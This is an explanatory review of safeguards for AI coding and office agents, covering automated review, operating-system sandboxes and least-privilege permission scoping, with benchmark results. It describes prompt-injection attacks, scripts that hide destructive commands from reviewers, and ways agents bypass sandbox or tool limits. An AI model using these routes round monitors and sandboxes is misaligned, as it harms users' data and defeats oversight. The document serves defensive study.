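The same test is more informative about automated review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automated review. Review seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked without it. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer, and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

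Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more confirmation from researchers Anthropic didn't hire. He describes an attack in which a software package includes instructions to download files before running its tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop this.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related weakness. In one example, a standard command for clearing out temporary files deletes only those files in one project, but in another, the build instructions make it delete the source code too. A reviewer that receives only the command can't tell the two projects apart.

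The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool with hidden destructive behaviour. In auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. This difference could be due to chance. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

Those percentages don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it, because the researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier. The runs without approval also used different surrounding software. But even a better classifier would not receive the contents of a script already in the project. Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to examine any script that the agent writes during the session, but they don't cover scripts that someone else wrote earlier.

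Wu and colleagues propose a reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and shows the result to a model. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the 102 tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set. The median decision took about three seconds.

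Caper can't take back anything that has left the container, so the researchers disconnected the container from the network. This works well for a programmer whose files are all in one place. It would help the bakery owner less, because her agent's worst mistakes would be emails it sent and refunds it paid.

### What operators may stop noticing

Anthropic tested whether auto mode blocks dangerous actions, but it didn't report whether operators still understand what their agents are doing. Approval prompts at least gave operators a chance to notice that an agent had misunderstood the task. Auto mode removes most of those prompts and encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions.

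Removing approval prompts takes away less than it may seem, because someone who approves 97% of them, most at a glance, isn't learning much from them. Still, operators need some way to find out what an agent did and why a check stopped it, and Michael and Roesner's complaint about opaque review applies here. In most sessions, the reason given for a block is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Operators who know where to look can find the blocked command and the full rule, but they still have to be able to understand them.

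timwei, who writes guides to Claude Code for beginners, describes what this is like. When an upload failed, the agent wanted to look through the passwords stored on timwei's computer to find out which account was being used. The classifier blocked it under the label "Credential Exploration". The agent stopped and supplied two commands for timwei to run by hand, and they solved the problem. Only then did timwei realise that they had been using auto mode every day without being able to say what it blocked.

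The classifier worked as intended here, and the agent complied with the block. But the operator then had to judge whether the two commands were safe. An experienced user can do that, but the bakery owner would probably just paste them in. Nothing would review them, because auto mode covers only what the agent does. A malicious web page that had influenced the agent could exploit the owner's trust.

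Plans offer a partial solution, since people seem to read them. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the task and writes a plan before changing any files. The operator can then approve the plan and let auto mode handle the individual actions. The bakery owner would read a plan in ordinary language and decide once whether the agent should change her prices and publish the new page. Nobody seems to have tested whether combining plan approval with auto mode helps people without training.

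Anthropic still advises operators to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems, and acknowledged that someone who already checks every action carefully might be less safe with it. Some experienced users don't let auto mode change live systems or contact other people without their approval. Evan Magnussen, who manages Garner Health's engineering platform, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

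An operator can get the same effect with "ask" rules. These match a command as written, so a rule for "git push", the usual command for uploading code, misses the same command with an extra option in the middle. They also require the operator to know in advance which actions are high-stakes. The bakery owner would recognise a refund or a message to all her customers as high-stakes, but she might not recognise the risk in a one-line command that lets anyone on the internet open her customer database.

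## Sandboxes that are on from the start

Approval prompts and automated review work only if a person or a model recognises a dangerous command before it runs. An operating-system sandbox limits what the command can reach while it runs, so the sandbox can prevent damage even if nobody recognised the danger beforehand.

### How a sandbox limits a command

When an agent runs a command on the bakery owner's laptop, the operating system normally runs it with her permissions, so the command can open her tax returns, change any of her files and contact any website. With a sandbox, the operating system gives the command fewer permissions and blocks anything they don't allow.

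A sandbox can limit a command's file access, network access and privileges. It lets the command write only to listed folders and makes everything else read-only. It cuts the direct network connection but may leave a route through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each website's name against an approved list. It also runs the command as an ordinary user who can't gain administrator rights, because an administrator could remove the other limits.

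One command often starts several other programs. Publishing a website might start a package installer, which starts a script that a stranger wrote. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that Codex starts inherit the same limits. The operating system passes the limits from each program to the next, so the agent can't escape them by having another program do the work. The sandbox also helps with the hidden destructive scripts that Wu and colleagues used against automated review, because it restricts the deletion itself.

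### One mistaken deletion

Suppose the bakery owner asks her agent to delete the old photos from her shop's website. The website's folder and her home folder each contain a subfolder called "Photos". The agent confuses the two and issues a command to delete the one in her home folder, which holds ten years of family pictures.

Without a sandbox, the operating system checks only whether the owner has permission to delete those files. She does, so they are deleted, usually without going to the recycle bin. An approval prompt would have shown her a folder name that looked right, and she would probably have said yes.

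Now suppose a sandbox allows writing only in the website's folder. Deleting a file counts as writing, so even if she approved the command, the operating system blocks the deletion of the pictures and returns an error such as "Operation not permitted".

The agent might then notice its mistake and correct the folder. It might also ask to run the same command outside the sandbox, and an owner who approves everything would approve that too. To protect her fully, the product has to remove that option. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) gives a Codex configuration that keeps the sandbox on and never asks for approval. Claude Code has a "strict sandbox mode" that stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. With either setting, some legitimate commands will fail too, and the owner will have to run them herself.

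A sandbox wouldn't have helped if the agent had deleted the wrong pages of the website, because the agent needs to be able to change those pages. She needs a backup to restore them.

### What three products switch on

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, it can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the workspace (the folder where the operator is using it), and it has no internet access unless the operator allows it. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese edition of its permissions guide, describes the same default for ChatGPT's desktop app, so people who have never written a program now get the sandbox too. To remove the limits in the app, an operator has to enable "Full access" in the general settings and then select it from a menu. The app warns that this significantly increases the risk of data loss and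 leaks.

Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. Even after an operator turns it on, it fails open unless she changes another setting, so Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing. The sandbox also doesn't work directly on Windows, so an operator with a Windows laptop would first have to install a Linux system inside Windows.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is closer to what the bakery needs. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that new tasks on its Pro and Max plans run in a temporary, isolated environment on the company's servers. The agent can reach the owner's computer only through the desktop app, and it can reach only the folders she has connected. It can change files there, but it asks before permanently deleting any, even if she has chosen to skip all other approvals. Anthropic's *What to expect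 with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that operators can't move tasks back to their own computers in the newest version.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation by default | On | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | The workspace | Anywhere the operator can, subject to rules and review | A temporary cloud environment; the agent can also change files in connected folders |
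| Internet access | Off | On, subject to rules and review | Depends on the account's network settings, which don't cover web search or connected services |
| How to remove the limits | Enable and select "Full access" | Already off; "/sandbox" opens the controls | No switch for cloud isolation in the newest version |

Sandboxes can also reduce approval prompts, because a product can let the agent work freely inside them. In 2025, before Claude Code had automated review, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

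A product without a sandbox can lead operators to choose riskier settings. Wiesen writes that before OpenAI built one for Windows, Codex users there had to either approve nearly every command, even for reading files, or let the agent do anything. Windows had isolation tools, but one was designed for apps whose needs are known in advance, and an agent's needs change with every request. Another wasn't available on Windows Home, the edition that comes with many laptops. OpenAI built its own system, which needs administrator permission once, during setup.

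### What the restrictions cost

Owners are likely to turn off a sandbox that keeps getting in their way, so a stricter one can lead to more harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent causes losses of $2,000 a year without a sandbox and $200 with one. If 10% of owners turn the sandbox off, the expected loss is $380. A stricter sandbox might cut the loss to $100, but if 20% of owners turned it off, the expected loss would rise to $480.

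In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder an agent. Their test, Boundary-Bench, adds limits to an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. The limits cover network access, files and privileges, the same three areas as above. The researchers tested twelve models, each paired with software that lets it act, including Codex and Claude Code. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction.

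At the first level, "control", the agent had full administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere. "Non-root" removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level, "NIST-derived high", was named after American government security standards. It blocked further ways of gaining privileges, made most folders read-only and allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 websites, mainly ones that developers use.

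| Level | Average success, all 89 tasks | Success on the 82 tasks possible at every level | Cost of running all twelve agents once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 74% | 72.5% | $993 |
| Non-root | 61% | 66.9% | $1,123 |
| NIST-derived high | 59% | 65.1% | $1,325 |

All twelve agents succeeded less often and cost more, but the amounts varied widely. At the strictest level, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its costs rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21%. Each agent attempted each task three times, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

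Removing administrator rights accounted for about 12 of the 14 points of lost success. An agent on the bakery owner's laptop would normally start without those rights, so the later step is more relevant to her. That step lowered success by another 2 points and raised the cost by 18%. These results probably understate the effect of read-only folders, since an ordinary user already can't write to most system folders and some tasks had already failed for that reason. They are also of little use for judging Codex's default, which allows no websites at all, or office work, which the tasks didn't cover.

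Restrictions had little effect when the usual way of doing a task still worked. Davidovich and colleagues identified those tasks by running the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest level. The solutions still worked for 50 tasks, on which the agents' success rate fell slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and their costs rose by 14% on average. For another 32 tasks, the benchmark's solution failed, but the researchers found a different one that the rules allowed. On these, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs rose to about 2.6 times the original.

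Installing software caused much of the trouble. Many of the usual solutions installed a program for the whole computer, which requires administrator rights and access to system folders. Agents could often install the same software inside the workspace instead, but this took more work. The limits on files and privileges alone broke the usual solution for 15 of the 32 tasks, the network limits alone broke it for 6, and both sets of limits affected the other 11.

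The remaining seven tasks were impossible at the strictest level. Six explicitly required the agent to put something in a read-only folder, and one required a file from a website that wasn't on the approved list. The researchers had chosen not to adjust the list to suit the tasks, and it left out 21 of the 30 websites that the usual solutions relied on. Yet the network limits alone made only one task impossible, because the agents could otherwise get what they needed from approved sites. A general list chosen in advance can allow a lot of work, at least in programming, where many sites offer copies of the same software.

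An operator could easily miss that the sandbox was causing problems, because the agents rarely gave up early. Of the extra failures on the 82 possible tasks, about 59% were agents running out of time and 37% were wrong solutions. The sandbox could also make successful work much more expensive. When one task was run 100 times with and without restrictions, the agent succeeded 84% of the time either way, but the restrictions nearly tripled the median cost.

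Some of this waste may be avoidable. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so the agents learned of them only through ordinary error messages. In runs where an agent tried to reach a blocked website, the system refused 10.5 connections on average, many of them repeated attempts at the same site. Claude Code's sandbox sends the agent a message naming the blocked website, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether such messages would save time or money. They also did not measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

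### Limits in code and limits in instructions

A vendor that says its agent "cannot write outside this folder" may only have instructed the model not to. Alternatively, the file-editing tool may reject such writes, or the operating system may block them for every program the agent starts. The operator would see no difference until something went wrong.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) reports experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI that tested which boundaries were enforced by code and which existed only as instructions. It used an established standard for security checks, which requires that a program cannot bypass or tamper with the check and that people can verify that it works. Rules written in the model's instructions, such as those that Aegis4All adds to OpenClaw, meet none of these conditions.

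Putting a check in code makes it stronger only if it covers every way the agent can take the action. Li and colleagues found that when an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it with a shell command. They tested whether boundaries held and did not measure how often real attacks get past them.

Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap, because it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file and web tools. If the bakery owner used a sandbox setting to hide her payroll folder, shell commands couldn't read it, but the built-in file reader still could unless a separate permission rule blocked it. Anthropic says operators can close such gaps by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, but few beginners could set one up.

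OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows shows how a limit can seem to work without being secure. It tried to block internet access by pointing programs' connection settings to an address where nothing would answer. Common tools followed the settings and failed to connect, but any program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account. Unless the operator allows internet access, the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account, even from programs that ignore the connection settings.

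### Accounts and exceptions

If an injected instruction makes the agent refund a customer, the request goes to PayPal through a connection the owner set up herself. The sandbox doesn't block it because the agent doesn't need to use a forbidden folder or website. The same is true of an email to all her customers or a file deleted from her cloud storage. Anthropic's guide to Cowork says that isolating the agent's code doesn't limit what the agent can read or do through connected apps. When the agent operates her screen directly, no sandbox separates it from her programs, although it asks before using each one.

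Some products add approval prompts for connected services. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for an action that the service's developer has labelled as destructive. This protection depends on the label being correct and on the owner reading the prompt. Limiting the connected account's permissions would offer firmer protection, but somebody has to work out which ones the task needs.

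Sandboxes also tend to restrict writing more than reading. By default, Codex and commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. This is much less dangerous while the network is closed, because the agent can't send the passwords anywhere. Each website the user approves may give the agent a way to send them out. Anthropic warns against broadly allowing sites such as GitHub, where an agent could upload stolen data. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site but not what the agent sends there.

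Most operators will eventually need to make exceptions to the sandbox, and large companies have specialists to choose them. OpenAI requires its own staff to use Codex's sandbox, keeps a list of expected websites and requires approval before the agent can visit an unfamiliar one. The bakery owner would make these decisions one at a time, in the middle of a task. Claude Code's prompt for a new website includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which allows the site in future sessions too.

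Other exceptions remove far more protection than they seem to. Most database programs can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved address, and the container software Docker doesn't work there either. Operators usually solve this by excluding the command from the sandbox, so it runs with their full access. If the excluded command runs a script in the working folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Permission rules can also let commands run outside the sandbox. If an owner has allowed all commands beginning with "curl", a common download tool, Claude Code can rerun a blocked curl command outside the sandbox without asking, unless she has turned on strict mode.

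Where possible, Anthropic recommends allowing access to a single folder or website instead, which keeps the command inside the sandbox. To do that, the owner has to find out what the program was trying to reach, but the error message may be only "Operation not permitted".

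## Asking a model which permissions a task needs

Giving an agent narrow access requires knowing which permissions each task needs. The bakery owner usually doesn't know this, but she can describe the task in ordinary words. Several research groups therefore propose having a model work out the permissions from her description. Other software then issues credentials for only those permissions. If she asks for a summary of this week's invoices, the agent can't issue refunds, even if it makes a mistake or receives an injected instruction to do so.

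Unlike the people in Yan's experiment, she writes no rules, and she sees a prompt only if a permission is missing. Her safety therefore depends on how well the model predicts which permissions the task needs.

### Two kinds of error

The model can grant a permission that the task doesn't need, or withhold one that it does. Researchers measure these errors with precision and recall. If G is the set of permissions the model grants and N is the set the task needs, then:

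precision = |G ∩ N| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ N| / |N|

Here |G ∩ N| is the number of permissions in both sets. Unneeded grants lower precision, and missing permissions lower recall.

Suppose some of this week's invoices arrived by email and the rest are in the accounting program, and the model answers the owner's request like this:

| Permission | Needed | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Yes | Yes |
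| Read messages | Yes | Yes |
| Open attachments | Yes | No |
| Read invoices in the accounting program | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail | No | Yes |
| Issue refunds | No | Yes |

The task needs three of the five permissions the model granted, so precision is 60%. The model granted three of the four permissions the task needs, so recall is 75%. Because of the missing permission, the summary leaves out every invoice that came as an attachment, possibly without the owner noticing. The two unneeded permissions let the agent send mail and pay out money.

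A model can easily get a perfect score on one measure by doing badly on the other. If the product has 20 permissions, granting all of them gives 100% recall but only 20% precision, while granting only mail search gives 100% precision but only 25% recall. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 score for the table above is 67%.

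None of these scores measures how dangerous an extra permission is. If the model had granted access to the calendar instead of refunds, precision would still be 60%, but the agent would be much safer. Recall can also make a system look more useful than it is, because one missing permission may prevent the agent from finishing the task. If a model includes each needed permission 95% of the time, independently of the others, a task that needs four will get all four only 81% of the time.

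### Coding agents make both errors

AuthBench, a test by Zheng Yan, Jingxiang Weng and colleagues (2026), examines whether coding agents understand least privilege. It studies how models infer a task's permissions before the work starts (*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, 2026). *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that the agents frequently left out necessary permissions and also granted unnecessary ones. Telling an agent that makes both errors to be stricter could reduce the unnecessary permissions, but it would also make the agent leave out more of the ones it needs.

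*From Procedures to Permissions* reports its own results on ClawArena-Team, a related test in which a main agent hands parts of a job to other agents and chooses which tools and files each may use. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a precision of 60% for tools and 35% for files, and it completed 45% of the tasks.

Training a model to do better requires examples of correct answers, which are hard to find. A log of a successful job lists every file the agent opened, including those it didn't need. The researchers instead used skills, like those OpenClaw loads, because these often describe the tools and files each step requires. They had a model carry out tasks based on skills, used a model to check the results, and kept 2,871 of 4,413 attempts as training examples.

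After training, precision rose to 73% for tools and 60% for files, and the model completed 57% of the tasks. In one task, the original model gave an image analyst a whole folder of satellite pictures, while the trained model gave it two pictures and one data file. Narrower access didn't reduce the amount of work done, at least in this test. But the trained model still gave out a lot of unnecessary file access.

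### Combining roles, tasks and company policy

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a more elaborate design, which combines a model's prediction with two other checks and grants a permission only if all three agree. A role ceiling lists every permission a department may ever use. A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Policy rules then forbid certain combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, except in departments whose written policy allows them.

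The system makes all these decisions before the task starts, and the agent receives only the resulting credentials. The agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, even if somebody manipulates it. If it later needs another credential, it has to ask a person or fail.

The test tasks came from an earlier paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). They were 600 synthetic requests to a fictional company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the fewest permissions, out of 15, that were enough to carry it out. Noyan used 500 of the requests to train RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics chip. Noyan used the other 100 to compare it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that received six examples.

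| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, averaged over the 15 permissions | 84% | 90% |
| F1 score, averaged the same way | 89% | 88% |
| Tasks given at least one unneeded permission | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied at least one needed permission | 11% | 21% |

Both models gave a confidence level for each permission. In this comparison, the system granted the riskiest permissions at 70% confidence or more and the least risky at 30% or more. Raising these thresholds reduces unneeded grants but also blocks more legitimate work. Noyan decided in advance that the classifier would be fit for use only if precision was at least 90% and fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tried.

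The system looks better on the headline measure, which is how much risk-weighted permission it removed compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the total weight, and the full system removed 84.4%.

This measure also gives credit for removing permissions that the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The tasks also needed few permissions. The 15 permissions have a total weight of 31, and the classifier left an average weight of 4.9 per task, of which about 0.5 was unneeded. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have had to leave at least 4.4, so it could have removed at most 86%. This is good evidence that giving an agent every permission is wasteful. But 23 of the 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed, which is too many for an owner with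 nobody to call for help.

The policy rules made no difference while the classifier was working, because no forbidden combination reached them. Without the classifier, they reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both halves of the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends applying these rules during the task, when an agent that has used one half tries to use the other, but hasn't tested this.

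The bakery would benefit less from the design than a large company would. The owner's role covers everything in the business, so a role ceiling would remove no permissions, and she probably has no written policy to derive rules from. That leaves the classifier, which Noyan trained and tested on the same six departments, so nobody knows how well it would work at a business outside its training data.

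Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a more accurate model. One permission, reading databases, accounted for 34% of the remaining unneeded access by weight, because it covers harmless and confidential records alike. The owner's mail account has the same limitation, since a model can't choose a narrower scope than the mail service offers.

### Predicting what a person would allow

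Other researchers try to predict the owner's decision. In a 2025 study of what data people let an assistant share, Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to answer for them. For each item, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

Participants' answers depended on the subject, the sensitivity of the data and the tool asking for it. For travel, they chose "always" for 44% of requests involving a calendar, but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant was looking for documents such as passport scans. Older participants chose "always" less often, and frequent AI users chose it more often. When the assistant asked only for data it needed, 17% of participants never chose "always", compared with 26% when it also mistakenly asked for data it didn't need.

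Each person's decisions were fairly consistent within a subject, and many people made similar decisions, so Wu and colleagues used both patterns to predict what a person would decide. They gave a language model the person's age, education, gender, attitudes to AI and privacy, and earlier decisions, along with the request, tool and type of data involved in each decision. They also used collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. When it produced a confident prediction, they gave that to the language model too.

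The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It approved 15% of the requests the person would have refused, and refused 15% of those the person would have approved. When it decided only the 26% of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the person had to decide the rest.

A short history of decisions helped a lot. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history, 77.7% after one to four queries, each of which could involve several types of data, and 85.1% with the full history of four to sixteen. A program that always said yes would have scored 69%, higher than the model with no history, because people had approved 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the dataset. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to safety, since that program would also have approved everything people wanted to refuse.

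The test also left out the harder cases, in which participants wanted to be asked again and so had no standing decision to predict. It counted only "always" and "never" answers, which made up fewer than half of the responses about data the assistant needed. The system did worst on payment details, which an invoicing agent handles. It was right about them 59% of the time, and it refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed.

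### Why approval and need differ

A model that perfectly predicts what a user will approve could still give an agent far too much access. The bakery owner may be happy for her agent to see the company's bank balance, but it doesn't need the balance to summarise invoices. If she would approve every request, an accurate model would give the agent access to everything. Wu and colleagues found that people usually agreed to share data they wrongly thought was necessary, and a system that learned from such answers would also grant that unnecessary access.

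Conversely, participants withheld passport information 54% of the time, although some bookings can't go ahead without it. People are free to withhold information that a booking requires, so their refusal doesn't show that the information is unnecessary.

A product could use both predictions by granting a permission only if the task needs it and the owner would allow it. If she would allow a permission that the task doesn't need, she loses nothing when the product withholds it. If the task needs a permission that she would refuse, the agent should explain the problem or find another way. Wu and colleagues suggest that real data, such as a child's name, could sometimes be replaced with dummy values.

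The two predictions also need different evidence. Asking people is the right way to find out what they would allow. Finding out what a task needs requires knowing the software, or removing a permission and checking whether the task still works.

### Vague requests and changing needs

If the owner types "deal with the invoices", she could want the agent to summarise them, chase them or pay them. No model can derive the right permissions from such an ambiguous request. Surapani and colleagues raise the same objection, and argue that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

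*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that shows the user a permission dialog when an action goes beyond what the stated task clearly covers. This prevents bad guesses about permissions, but users who write vague requests will again have to answer approval prompts.

Another approach is to give the model a simpler question. In *ceLLMate* (2025), a system for agents that use a web browser, each website's developers write the possible policies in advance. The model only selects the ones that fit the task and fills in the details, which current models did with over 94% accuracy. The developers know what each action on their site does, so neither the owner nor the model has to work that out. However, this protects the owner only on websites whose developers have written policies.

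Even a clear request may have several correct answers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one smallest sufficient set for about 30% of tasks using Microsoft's permissions. A test that accepts only one of those sets will mark some correct predictions as wrong.

The permissions an agent needs also change as it works. For example, it may discover that a supplier's invoice is in a shared folder that nobody mentioned. Granting access to the folder from the start would give the agent access it may never use, and refusing access would stop the job. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that declares in advance which extra resources a task might require. The agent can request a listed resource for a particular step but can't add to the list, and PORTICO withdraws access when the step ends. Someone or something still has to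 predict which resources to list, but listing too many does less harm when the agent holds each one only briefly.

### When a stranger's text shapes the prediction

An attacker could write in an invoice that the task requires access to the whole bank account. Noyan's classifier avoids the simplest form of this attack because it reads the owner's request before the agent opens any mail. But the owner may paste a customer's email into her request, making that email part of the task description. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would then grant too much access. No task in the evaluation contained an attack, so the evaluation did not measure how often this one would succeed.

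Correct permissions can also be misused. An agent that sends payment reminders needs to send mail, but an injected instruction could make it send the customer list to an attacker. *MetaPermit* (2026) therefore checks individual actions. A model judges five things, including whether the tool is necessary for the goal and whether details such as the recipient or account number fit that goal. Fixed rules then determine what happens. For example, the model may judge that the mail tool is necessary but that an address copied from a stranger's message doesn't fit the goal. An attacker can't change the rules but could still try to mislead the model that makes the judgements.

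### Making permissions cost something

In these designs, the agent's planner, the model that chooses its next action, generally learns about a limit only when it blocks an action. The planner has no reason to choose a less powerful tool over a more powerful one when both would work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The paper proposes attaching a penalty to permissions and showing it to the planner.

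The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can temporarily borrow others within limits set by its owner. Borrowed permissions expire automatically, and more powerful ones expire sooner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the agent falls back to its baseline. However much budget remains, the agent can never hold certain combinations of permissions, in particular access to untrusted input and sensitive data together with a way to send information out or change something outside.

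The cost of borrowed permissions per minute is:

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over everything borrowed. The weight w reflects power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present. With one of the three dangerous elements present, s is 1.5. With two, s is 3, and the system refuses the third.

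Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repairs a public software project. The agent has already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change the code introduces a second dangerous element and raises the charge to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A sensible planner reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six minutes. The rate for those six minutes is 14 instead of 12 because this is its second request. The total charge is 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

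In the second example, a bug report contains an injected instruction to collect the owner's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private project a minute, and the price rises until it can't afford the ninth. The owner then gets a single request for 22 private projects from an agent that is supposed to be summarising bug reports, which should look suspicious even to a beginner. The system blocks the agent from publishing anything, because the session already combines a stranger's text with private data. It keeps blocking the agent after the loans expire, since the agent may still have the code in its memory.

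These figures come from a simulation with illustrative numbers, and nobody has tested the idea with a working agent. Planners might ignore the prices, or save units by doing the job badly. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices without a budget, and agents that have both prices and a budget. The ceiling and the budget would hold even if the planner ignored the prices, as long as every route to the owner's accounts goes through the system and it labels sensitive data and outside channels correctly. But the budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, so it may not stop a leak that takes seconds.

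Somebody also has to choose the design's baseline, envelope, ceiling and prices. Parkinson and colleagues assign the ceiling to an organisation's security staff, which the bakery doesn't have, so the product's maker would have to supply sensible settings. The ceiling would also interfere with the job the bakery's owner installed the agent for. To chase late payments, the agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and sends them messages, and the ceiling forbids that combination. Parkinson and colleagues would allow such work through an exception that the owner approves each time, or through a trusted process that passes cleaned-up data to a separate session. Unless the maker builds that process, she will be back to approving reminders one by one.

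## Computing and testing the smallest sufficient set of permissions

Instead of relying on a model to predict what access an agent needs, software can look up which permissions each step in the agent's plan requires and calculate the smallest set that covers them all. If the software can repeat the task safely, it can also remove a permission and check whether the task still works. Both approaches still use a model for part of the work, but the calculation or test determines which permissions are enough.

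### How MiniScope chooses scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and its owner's accounts. The agent starts with no permissions. Before acting, it submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make, such as "get message" and "send message". MiniScope calculates which permission scopes the plan requires and asks the owner to approve any she hasn't already granted. It then checks each call against the granted scopes before forwarding it, and never gives the agent her real credentials.

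The calculation relies on the services' documentation, which lists the methods (individual operations) that each scope allows. MiniScope places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first allows every method the second does and more. Ranking scopes by their names would produce mistakes. For example, Google Calendar's scope for reading public events sounds narrower than its scope for reading events in general, but allows more methods.

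Several scopes may allow the same method, as happens with 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore give a larger total than necessary, because one medium-sized scope might have covered several calls. MiniScope avoids this with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the cheapest combination of whole-number choices. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if MiniScope grants the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then:

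minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v)

so that, for every call i in the plan, Σ x(v) ≥ 1 over the scopes that allow call i

The condition means that each call needs at least one granted scope that allows it. The paper's version sums over every scope v for which subtree(v) ∩ S(i) is not empty, where S(i) is the set of scopes that the service lists for call i, and subtree(v) is v and all the scopes below it. Both versions have the same solution because a scope allows everything that the scopes below it allow.

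MiniScope can use any measure of a scope's risk. Zhu and colleagues use the number of methods that the scope allows. If the owner has already granted some scopes, MiniScope keeps those and looks for the addition with the least risk.

### A small example by hand

Suppose the bakery owner asks her agent to read a customer's email and send a reply. Her mail service offers three scopes (the numbers are invented):

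| Scope | Allows "get message" | Allows "send message" | Methods allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | No | 12 |
| Send | No | Yes | 4 |
| Full mailbox | Yes | Yes | 50 |

Let r, s and f be the variables for the three scopes. The problem is to minimise 12r + 4s + 50f subject to r + f ≥ 1 (at least one granted scope allows reading) and s + f ≥ 1 (at least one allows sending).

If f is 1, the cost is at least 50. If f is 0, both r and s have to be 1, and the cost is 12 + 4 = 16. MiniScope would therefore request "Read" and "Send", and the agent couldn't delete any mail.

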